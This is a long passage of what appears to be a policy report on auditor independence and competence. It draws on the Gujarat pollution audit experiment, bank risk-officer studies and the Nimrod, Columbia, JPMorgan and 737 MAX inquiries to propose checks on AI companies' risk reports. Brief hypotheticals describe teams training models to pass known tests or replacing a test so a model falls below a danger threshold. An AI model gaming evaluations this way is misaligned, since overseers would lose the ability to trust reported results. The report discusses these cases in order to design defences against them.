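| *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* | Researchers, including current and former frontier company staff | Asked mostly about automating research |

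The wider literature has similar gaps. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants per study, and only two used controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia. People who agree to an interview about ethics at work probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and may be more frustrated. Companies that give researchers access may also have less to hide.

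Interviews are useful for learning why a form goes unread, but not for measuring how often that happens. If 20 of 27 interviewees say their reports make no difference, that doesn't establish that about three-quarters of reports make no difference, because others involved in the decisions may remember them differently.

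## Experiments and statistics on independent auditors and risk officers

To measure how often pressure changes a report, researchers need to change who hires and pays the assessor, then compare the reports with the truth. The best experiment of this kind was in Gujarat, India, where auditors had to report how much pollution came out of factories' pipes and chimneys.

### Factories that chose their own auditors

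In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. A private audit firm visits each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm.

The court required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. These safeguards did not work well, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not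 taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners went to court to get rid of the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed them up.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

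Under the new system, each factory had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

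The new system made the auditors more independent without making them less informed, because they still had the same access to the factory and took samples from the same outlets.

### What the second readings revealed

One of the pollutants was fine dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for dust, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the engineering colleges measured the same chimneys, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. The auditors had apparently been making up readings low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious, rather than measuring factories that had cleaned up just enough to comply.

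The pattern was similar across all the pollutants, as these approximate figures from the end of the second year show.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% |
| New system | 67% | 62% |

The gap between the auditors' reports and the re-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more violations when the factory wasn't paying them, so the result isn't explained by better firms being more willing to join the new system.

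Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system (a standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

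Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over smaller violations. When its own inspectors found a factory less than 50% over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% when they found one at more than ten times the limit. More truthful audit reports therefore changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

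Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and who checked, all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Some weaker evidence suggests that pay mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began. But Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to work much less well separately. If factories can still choose their auditors, for example, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. And if nobody checks the auditors, they could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

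The new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, including the cost of cutting pollution. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that two years is a short time and that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Biased judgements that feel honest

An assessor can be biased without realising it, whereas an auditor who reports a reading he never took presumably knows he is lying. A bonus for accuracy may do less to correct unconscious bias than deliberate lying. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called such bias "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and three of them published experiments on it in 2010.

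*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four firms judged five accounting problems. Each problem described a company whose accounts stretched the rules. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The effect is modest, but the client was imaginary and the auditors earned nothing by pleasing it. They had also just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which probably made them wary of bias.

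The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four. In each group, one person played the buyer of a company, another played the seller, and each had an agent. The agents first gave their clients an opinion on the company's value. They then gave the experimenters an estimate that the clients never saw, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of eight professors had settled on. Although all the agents had read the same information, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

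The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Moore and colleagues expected money and friendship to worsen the bias but found no clear sign that either did. Agents paid a flat fee were also biased, although they gained nothing from it. In a third experiment, some agents chatted with their clients about home towns and hobbies before starting, some sat beside their clients and only exchanged paperwork, and some never met them. The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly between the three groups. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but with only 56 agents in total, this could be chance.

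These are laboratory results, and a real auditor risks prosecution or a lawsuit for getting things badly wrong. The agents may also have repeated in private what they had said in public to be consistent. Even so, someone who has just argued for one side seems a poor choice for a neutral judge, however honest they are.

For an AI company, this suggests that taking the research team's side biases a compliance officer more than working closely with the team does. Suppose a compliance officer helps a research lead prepare the case for launching a model, and a week later has to write the company's assessment of the model's risks. She will probably find her own arguments convincing. A colleague who attended the same meetings but didn't work on the case would know as much and might judge it more fairly.

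Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a single credit rating agency, where one team issued ratings and another monitored them. When the two teams disagreed about complicated bundles of debt, the monitoring team was more accurate, and the size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades. The rating team was closer to the business, which may have made it more generous. But the teams may also have differed in skill or in what they knew at the time.

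### Banks with stronger risk management

Nobody has randomly assigned risk officers to banks, so researchers have to compare banks that made different choices. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 US bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The researchers scored each bank's risk management from 1994 to 2009 on six points. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. On the other two, banks scored higher if an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and if the committee met more often than average.

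Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by its average fall in share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. The typical fall was 4.7%. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had an average fall of about 4.4% the following year, or about 4.1% when they compared each bank only with itself over time. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. *Risk governance*, a later study of US banks, also links banks' performance and exposure to extreme losses with how their boards set limits on risk.

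The main difficulty is that a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, without the first causing the second. Comparing the same bank over time removes lasting differences in culture, but a bank that suddenly becomes more cautious could still do both at once. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size. Their results held up, but the two researchers acknowledge that the explanations are very hard to separate.

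The problem looks serious because they also found that banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management afterwards, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. If their losses didn't change how these banks managed risk, their risk-taking was probably a settled habit, and the weak risk office may have been a result of it.

The index also measures status better than independence, because it covers the risk officer's rank and pay but not who can dismiss her or whether traders show her their positions. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, the smaller share price falls and lower rates of bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight. A risk officer may achieve little if no director understands what she is talking about. However, neither measure by itself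 was significantly linked to risk in comparisons of each bank with its own past.

### Risk officers who brought in more risk

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin asked why US banks bought so many new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a share price) after regulators had tried to make banks safer and many banks had appointed chief risk officers. They used data on the 157 largest US banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), and found that banks with a chief risk officer were far more likely to be overexposed to the riskiest new derivatives.

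Pernell and colleagues give two explanations, the first of which is how the officers understood their job. Earlier research had found that compliance specialists tend to exaggerate what the law requires, which makes their work seem more important. But chief risk officers had learned to maximise profit for a given amount of risk, and they promoted themselves on that basis. If a bank was taking less risk than regulators allowed, the officers saw a wasted opportunity. "The thinking was that this margin for error didn't serve shareholders," Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release. Derivatives helped banks get closer to the regulatory limit.

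The second explanation is moral licensing, the tendency of people to feel freer to act irresponsibly after they have acted responsibly. Once a bank has a risk officer, a trading manager may stop asking whether a trade is too dangerous, because that is now somebody else's job.

This could easily happen at an AI company. A research lead who used to worry about a model might relax after the company hires a head of risk, and stop mentioning small oddities in the test results. The Three Lines Model is meant to prevent this by leaving her responsible for the risk, but she may not feel responsible if another department signs the form. A company could look for licensing by counting how many concerns researchers raise themselves before and after it creates a central risk office. A fall would be a bad sign unless the models had become safer.

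The evidence for licensing at banks is indirect, because records of a bank's holdings do not show what its managers were thinking. Other people also had reasons to want derivatives. An earlier paper, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), points to chief executives and fund managers as well as risk officers.

Cause and effect might also run the other way, since a bank that plans to trade a lot of derivatives has more need of a risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this, as banks with bigger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management the following year. Researchers who find risk officers and derivatives together could therefore wrongly conclude that the officers led to the trading.

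### Why the two bank studies seem to clash

Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli looked mostly at how important the officer was and how closely the board paid attention. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, 40% of banks had such an officer in 1994 and all of them did by 2008. That includes the banks that did badly in 2008, so the title alone was not enough to protect a bank.

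A study of whether banks have chief risk officers would treat these two hypothetical banks as the same. The first bank's risk officer is a middle-ranking manager whose bonus depends on profits, and she recommends a new derivative because it promises a high return for its official level of risk. The second bank's risk officer is one of its five best-paid executives. A former banker on the board's risk committee asks her every month what could go wrong, and she turns the same derivative down.

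The two studies also measured different outcomes, one looking at derivatives and the other at falls in share prices. Ellul and Yerramilli checked derivatives too, and found no significant link between a bank's risk management before the crisis and how much it traded them during the crisis. Both results could be true if a strong risk office reduces a bank's losses without reducing its trading, perhaps by getting it to hedge or to lend more carefully.

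Risk officers also do different jobs at different banks. Mikes found that some banks' risk specialists concentrated on measuring risk, while others distrusted the numbers and gave top managers their opinions about what might happen next. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some risk departments that wanted to advise on important decisions and others that wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance. An officer who wants risk built into performance measures might be more likely to treat unused risk as a waste, though neither study tested that.

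AI safety frameworks could encourage the same attitude. If a framework allows a company to launch any model below a certain threshold, a risk officer may come to see her job as getting models just under it. She could do this eagerly even if she were independent of the research team. The board can make this less likely by explaining the purpose of her job and by not tying her pay to successful launches.

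### Independence together with competence

An auditor has to be able to find a problem and willing to report it. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, tested whether internal auditors need both qualities to keep a company's accounts accurate. They used survey answers from 189 chief internal auditors at Fortune 1000 companies for the 2009 financial year. They measured competence by the audit team's average hourly cost, assuming that better auditors cost more.

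Researchers found that internal audit improved financial reporting only when the team was both independent and competent. A hypothetical example shows why the benefit of each might depend on the other. Suppose a weak audit team finds 20% of serious problems and a strong one finds 80%. If managers can pressure the auditors so that only 20% of what they find reaches the board, replacing the weak team with the strong one raises the share of problems the board hears about from 4% to 16%. If the auditors are independent and report 90% of what they find, the same change raises it from 18% to 72%.

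Freeing the weak team from pressure gains the board only 14 percentage points, compared with 56 for the strong team. An AI company that separates its compliance team from research but doesn't hire anyone who can read a test log should expect the smaller gain.

The study is limited because it covers a single year and relies on chief auditors to describe their own departments. A company that pays for expensive auditors may also pay for a better finance department, which would itself make fewer mistakes. *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* partly addresses these problems by using LinkedIn profiles to follow individual auditors over time. It links more experienced, better educated and larger audit teams to fewer misstatements. It also finds that companies improve their audit teams after something goes wrong, so a study of a single year could make good auditors look ineffective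 if they had just joined a company with a poor recent record.

Auditors also need access, since even a competent auditor can't assess a test that nobody tells her about. Bank supervisors' idea of "effective challenge" includes influence as well, because a board can hear about 72% of the problems and ignore them all.

### When companies keep their promises

AI companies' safety frameworks began as promises to regulate themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when such promises lead to better behaviour in a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when the promises were made without an explicit threat of punishment.

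Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel therefore conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

These facilities chose to make their promises, and facilities that volunteer may be better run than others. Regulators also choose which facilities to watch closely, so those facilities may differ from others in ways the researchers could not see. Still, the findings fit what happened in Gujarat, where the dirtiest factories improved because they had the most to fear.

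These results also raise a doubt about AI laws, because California's fines are a much weaker threat to a large developer than losing electricity is to a textile plant. Better reports might change little at an AI company unless the regulator, the board or customers would take serious action over a bad one.

### What an AI company could re-check

The Gujarat system worked because an engineer could measure the same chimney again. Some claims in a system card can also be rechecked, and in one way more easily, because a company can save an exact copy of a model, while a chimney's smoke changes from day to day. If the company reports that the model refused 91% of harmful requests, a second team can run the same requests on the same copy. The team would also need the original settings, since the result may depend on which tools the model had or how many attempts the testers made.

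| Claim in a report | Could a second team re-measure it? |
|---|---|
| The model refused 91% of harmful requests | Yes, by repeating the test on a saved copy |
| The company monitored every training run | Mostly, by comparing the monitoring records with the computing records |
| Experts could not get past the safeguards | Partly, because new experts can try, but their failure would not prove that nobody can succeed |
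| The risk of a catastrophe is low | No, since there is nothing to measure directly |

A company or regulator could copy much of the Gujarat system for the first two kinds of claim. Re-checkers would need to repeat only some of the tests. Suppose a report contains 40 test results, five of them false, and a second team repeats eight chosen at random. The team has about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. If the company doesn't know in advance which eight will be repeated, it has a reason to get all 40 right.

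Surprise also matters because factories in both systems knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters for the day. The re-checkers arrived without warning. Similarly, a research team that knows which tests an assessor will run could train the model to do well on those tests and neglect the rest.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, so choosing one at random would not change much. A new assessor would also need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complicated settings, such as financial audits, it may be better to assign an auditor for more than a year at a time. An AI assessor with a fixed term of two or three years, paid from a central fund, would have that time and no reason to worry about whether the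 company would rehire it.

None of this works for the last claim in the table, which is usually the most important. If one assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in ten thousand, and nothing happens for five years, nobody can tell which of them deserves the bonus for accuracy. A company could score them against a panel of outside experts, as Moore and colleagues did with their eight professors. But the experts might all share a mistake, and in those experiments people who had taken a side stayed biased even when they were paid to match the panel. For judgements like this, it is probably more useful to choose assessors who have never had to argue for the launch and let them see everything its advocates have seen.

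## Accident and loss inquiries into safety and risk reports that did not guide decisions

After a disaster, an official inquiry can demand evidence that researchers rarely get, including drafts, emails and testimony about who read a report before signing it. Robinson wanted AI companies to be as careful as nuclear plants and airports, but organisations with elaborate safety procedures have also produced assessments that failed to prevent the harm they addressed. Inquiries into two air disasters, the loss of a space shuttle and a bank's trading loss traced how this happened.

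### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The fire began in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a pipe that could reach about 400 degrees.

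The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Much of the review is about the aircraft's safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe. Since 2002, regulations had required one for every type of military aircraft. An AI company's risk report has a similar purpose.

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005, according to the executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, which should have known the aircraft because its predecessors had designed it, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence, the customer, managed the work, carried out the third phase and had the power to demand changes. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *Normalisation of deviance*,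 in the London Review of Books, quotes the Haddon-Cave review as putting the cost of the safety case at over £400,000.

BAE left 40% of the hazards marked "open" and 30% "unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed XV230, a fire started by the hot pipe, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE recommended only "further work". At meetings in 2004 to hand over the results, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards were still open.

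The project team could have found this out by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it didn't. It had left a fairly junior employee to manage the task with too little supervision. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then went through the remaining hazards itself and rated the fire risk "tolerable". Eight years after the review, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

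QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE and could have asked to see every page, but its independence made little difference because it did not use it. The project team was QinetiQ's customer, which may have discouraged awkward questions, but Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. That assumption probably made them less likely to read several volumes of evidence that the aircraft was safe.

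The crews who flew the Nimrods and the engineers who repaired them at RAF Kinloss in Scotland, the aircraft's home base, might have been less confident. None of them had any part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave calling the Nimrod safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". But it may not have been performative in the strict sense. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, that the ministry would have dealt with it, and that XV230 would not have been lost. If so, a different finding would have changed what happened, and the fault lay in the quality of the work. However, the ministry had responded weakly to an actual duct failure, and might not have responded much better to a written warning. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave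 thinks this should have been a "wake up call", but XV230 was still flying with the same design flaw almost two years later.

### A warning dismissed as crew-room talk

In 1998 the ministry had received a better report, an independent review of the Nimrod fleet that it had requested from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety. The review team warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, quotes notes of a meeting two months later in which these concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from ordinary staff at Kinloss ten years later.

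The 1998 report came from an independent team that had looked closely at how the fleet worked but had no power to make anyone respond. The reorganisations that followed eliminated the team's parent inspectorate, the post of chief engineer of the RAF and the ministry's full airworthiness audits.

Those reorganisations came with a target of cutting the running costs of military logistics by 20% in about five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The leader of the Nimrod project team was responsible for both delivering savings and keeping the aircraft safe. He told the inquiry that he sometimes felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave thought this partly explained the team leader's failures but did not excuse them.

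A research lead at an AI company has a similar conflict if she must both launch a model on time and judge its risks. She may neglect the risk assessment without deciding to, because people ask her about the launch every day but about the assessment only once a quarter.

### Bringing the safety case back in-house

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind people that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. He recommended that the military write them itself, keep them short, and give a major role to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted an independent authority to regulate airworthiness. In December 2009 the government said it would create one, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The military's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term "safety cases", though it devotes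 a chapter to their pitfalls.

Haddon-Cave wanted insiders to write the assessments, with an independent regulator above them. Insiders are better suited to the writing because it requires knowing how people really use the system. Whoever checks their work has to be free to disagree with them, which is consistent with the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors became more truthful when outsiders chose and paid them.

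He also took up advice from the safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not, since no system is absolutely safe. Authors who set out to prove that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is, and they are more likely to notice open hazards if they have to list the risks that nobody has yet controlled. An executive who reads only the first page might notice those hazards too.

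BAE said in response to the review that the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some uncertainty about the fire will remain. This does not excuse the safety case, because the hazards were unresolved regardless of what started the fire.

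### Columbia's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined the assessments that NASA, the US space agency, had made before and after the strike.

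The design requirements did not allow foam from the external tank to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most launches for which NASA had usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters. At the readiness review before the next flight, the team responsible for the tank reported that the shuttle was safe to fly with no added risk, and managers agreed. The deadline they set for explaining the foam loss was after Columbia's launch.

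While Columbia was in orbit, a group of engineers tried to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit its wing. Their software had been tested on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but shuttle programme managers did not pursue the request. Without photographs, the engineers could not show that the wing was badly damaged, and the managers took this lack of proof as a sign that the shuttle was safe. The managers heard the engineers' result in a short oral summary that left out most of the uncertainty.

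NASA's safety staff also attended these meetings and were supposed to question the engineers and managers, but the board found that the safety staff were mostly silent. They depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. The board concluded that they could either approve the programme's decisions without question or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always knew more.

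The safety staff therefore lacked both independence and access, even though they attended the meetings. Paying them from a separate budget would alone have made it safer for them to object, but they would still have lost the argument. If NASA had given them more engineers but left the programme in charge of their budget, they might have found the problem and kept quiet.

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board's chapter *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that this did not reflect reality and that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision. AI companies make similar promises about their employees' freedom to object, and a regulator could check these promises by asking when an employee last stopped work.

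Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before the shuttle flew again. One was to create an independent technical authority, whose engineers would be funded by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. It would control the technical requirements and every waiver. Under this system, the shuttle's managers could not have decided on their own to accept falling foam. The board also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. NASA agreed in its follow-up, *Organizational Structure*, that its safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence".

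An AI company that adopted this idea would give control of its danger thresholds to people who aren't responsible for the launch. OpenAI's leaders or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would need a waiver from one of those people to exceed a threshold, and that person would need enough technical staff to know when to refuse. But launch managers might stop worrying about a risk once another office was in charge of the rule, as Pernell and her colleagues suspected bank traders did.

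### JPMorgan's new risk model

In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a huge portfolio of derivatives tied to the risk that companies would default. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) and a report by the bank's management task force describe how the office's risk controls failed.

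One control was value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank's own limit. Executives raised both limits temporarily, partly because they expected a new model to produce lower figures. The analyst in the office who had designed the model worked for the trading side and had never built a value-at-risk model before.

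The bank had a separate Model Review Group to check such models. On paper, the group provided the "effective challenge" that US supervisors had called for less than a year earlier. It approved the new model at the end of January. The portfolio's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which made the traders' positions look much safer than under the old model.

According to the task force, the group asked for only limited testing of the model against past results and did not examine those results closely enough. It knew that staff had to copy numbers by hand from one spreadsheet to another, and it accepted a promise to automate this later. The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the trading side hurried the reviewers and may have made them more willing to overlook such flaws.

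The task force later found that one spreadsheet mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet would give 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 instead of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The error probably made prices look about half as volatile as they were. To find it, a reviewer would have had to open the spreadsheet and redo one line, needing only a calculator for the arithmetic.

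In February, another of the bank's risk measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, a warning that proved very accurate. A senior risk manager in the Chief Investment Office dismissed the figure as "garbage". He was employed to manage risk and had seen the figure, so neither his job title nor a lack of information explains his reaction. The subcommittee found that the office's risk staff often joined the traders in attacking measures that made the portfolio look dangerous.

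JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. According to a passage of the Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), managers, risk staff and traders routinely received reports of these breaches, but the bank mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. People had come to see a breach as a sign that the limit was too low.

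The subcommittee wanted regulators to investigate any new risk model that greatly reduces a bank's apparent risk. An AI company could adopt a similar rule. Suppose an AI model scores just above a danger threshold, and within days the research team replaces the test with one it considers more realistic, on which the model scores well below the threshold. The new test may be better, but the company should still report both scores and have someone with no stake in launching on time check why they differ.

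### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving a false reading from a single sensor.

The FAA has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can use it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" acted on the FAA's behalf while staying on the company's payroll. The arrangement has a sensible purpose, since Boeing's engineers know more about its aircraft than a government office can, but the House Transportation Committee (2020) concluded that it also created "inherent conflicts of interest".

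The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

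Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorized representatives suggests one reason for such silence. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure kept the four quiet about the simulator test. They may have thought the test unimportant or assumed that the FAA already knew.

The FAA had the opposite problem. It was independent of Boeing but poorly informed. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the aircraft's development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of the change. They agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

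In December 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had the power to ground the fleet, but it let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months after the estimate. FAA officials seem to have judged that the instructions they had already issued to pilots would keep the risk low enough until the software was ready.

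The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the 737 MAX report, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Boeing replied that it was dedicated to changing. The FAA welcomed the scrutiny but said its certification procedures "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

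In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept the delegation system but requires the FAA to approve the representatives Boeing chooses and to give them advisers from its own staff. The law also bans company supervisors from interfering with the representatives' work. The METR staff inside Anthropic are in nearly the opposite position, since the company they examine does not employ them.

### Why the same remedy would not have worked everywhere

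| Assessor | Independence | Knowledge | What the assessor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| QinetiQ, on the Nimrod | Separate from BAE, but working for the ministry's project team | Could have read BAE's reports, but didn't | Signed off the safety case |
| NASA's safety staff | Relied on the shuttle programme for funding | Attended the meetings, but could not do their own analysis | Raised few objections |
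| JPMorgan's Model Review Group | Separate from the traders, but under pressure from them | Knew about some of the model's flaws | Approved the model |
| Boeing's authorized representatives | Employed by Boeing | Knew the aircraft in detail | Did not report a worrying test to the FAA |
| The FAA | A public agency, though Boeing had influence with its managers | Poorly informed before the first crash, better afterwards | Certified the aircraft, then let it keep flying |

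Taken alone, the Boeing case suggests moving assessors out of the company, but the Nimrod case is a reason to be wary of this, because an outside adviser there added only a signature. An AI company that creates a separate compliance department to avoid Boeing's problem can end up with the Nimrod's. Its compliance officers would have no stake in the launch, but they would sign a system card full of tests they had neither seen nor understood.

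How far each warning got also matters. Boeing employees could have passed on the simulator result but did not. The Nimrod's fire hazard was in a report that the customer did not read properly. At JPMorgan, the forecast of a $6.3 billion loss reached a risk manager who didn't believe it. FAA officials who could have grounded the aircraft had access to the agency's estimate of 15 crashes. A more independent assessor would probably have helped most with the simulator result. For the Nimrod, it might have been enough to require whoever signed the safety case to write out the three worst open hazards in their own words. The FAA needed a rule, set before the first crash, stating how high a crash estimate had to be for it to ground a fleet.

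OpenAI's 30-minute limit on dismissing a security alarm is a rule of that last kind. Capability thresholds are too, as long as executives cannot change them during a dispute, the way JPMorgan raised its limits.

Small organisations have this problem too. The London Review of Books article compares the Nimrod safety case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The plan listed quality awards the butcher did not have and gave a physically impossible cooling speed for his meat. It did not cover bought-in products, and mistakes in handling those caused the outbreak. Inspectors visited the shop but did not notice the plan's problems. They had no financial interest in the butcher and could look in his fridges, so a lack of independence or access does not explain this very well. They may have checked that he had a plan without asking whether it could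 be true.

### Audits that look for missing paperwork

Inquiries often find that auditors had visited before an accident and given a good report. Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. Haddon-Cave recalled in his speech that one witness, a former railway inspector, had complained to Cullen that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom examined whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military audits seven or eight years after Cullen had reported it, which suggests that reporting the fault was not enough to fix it.

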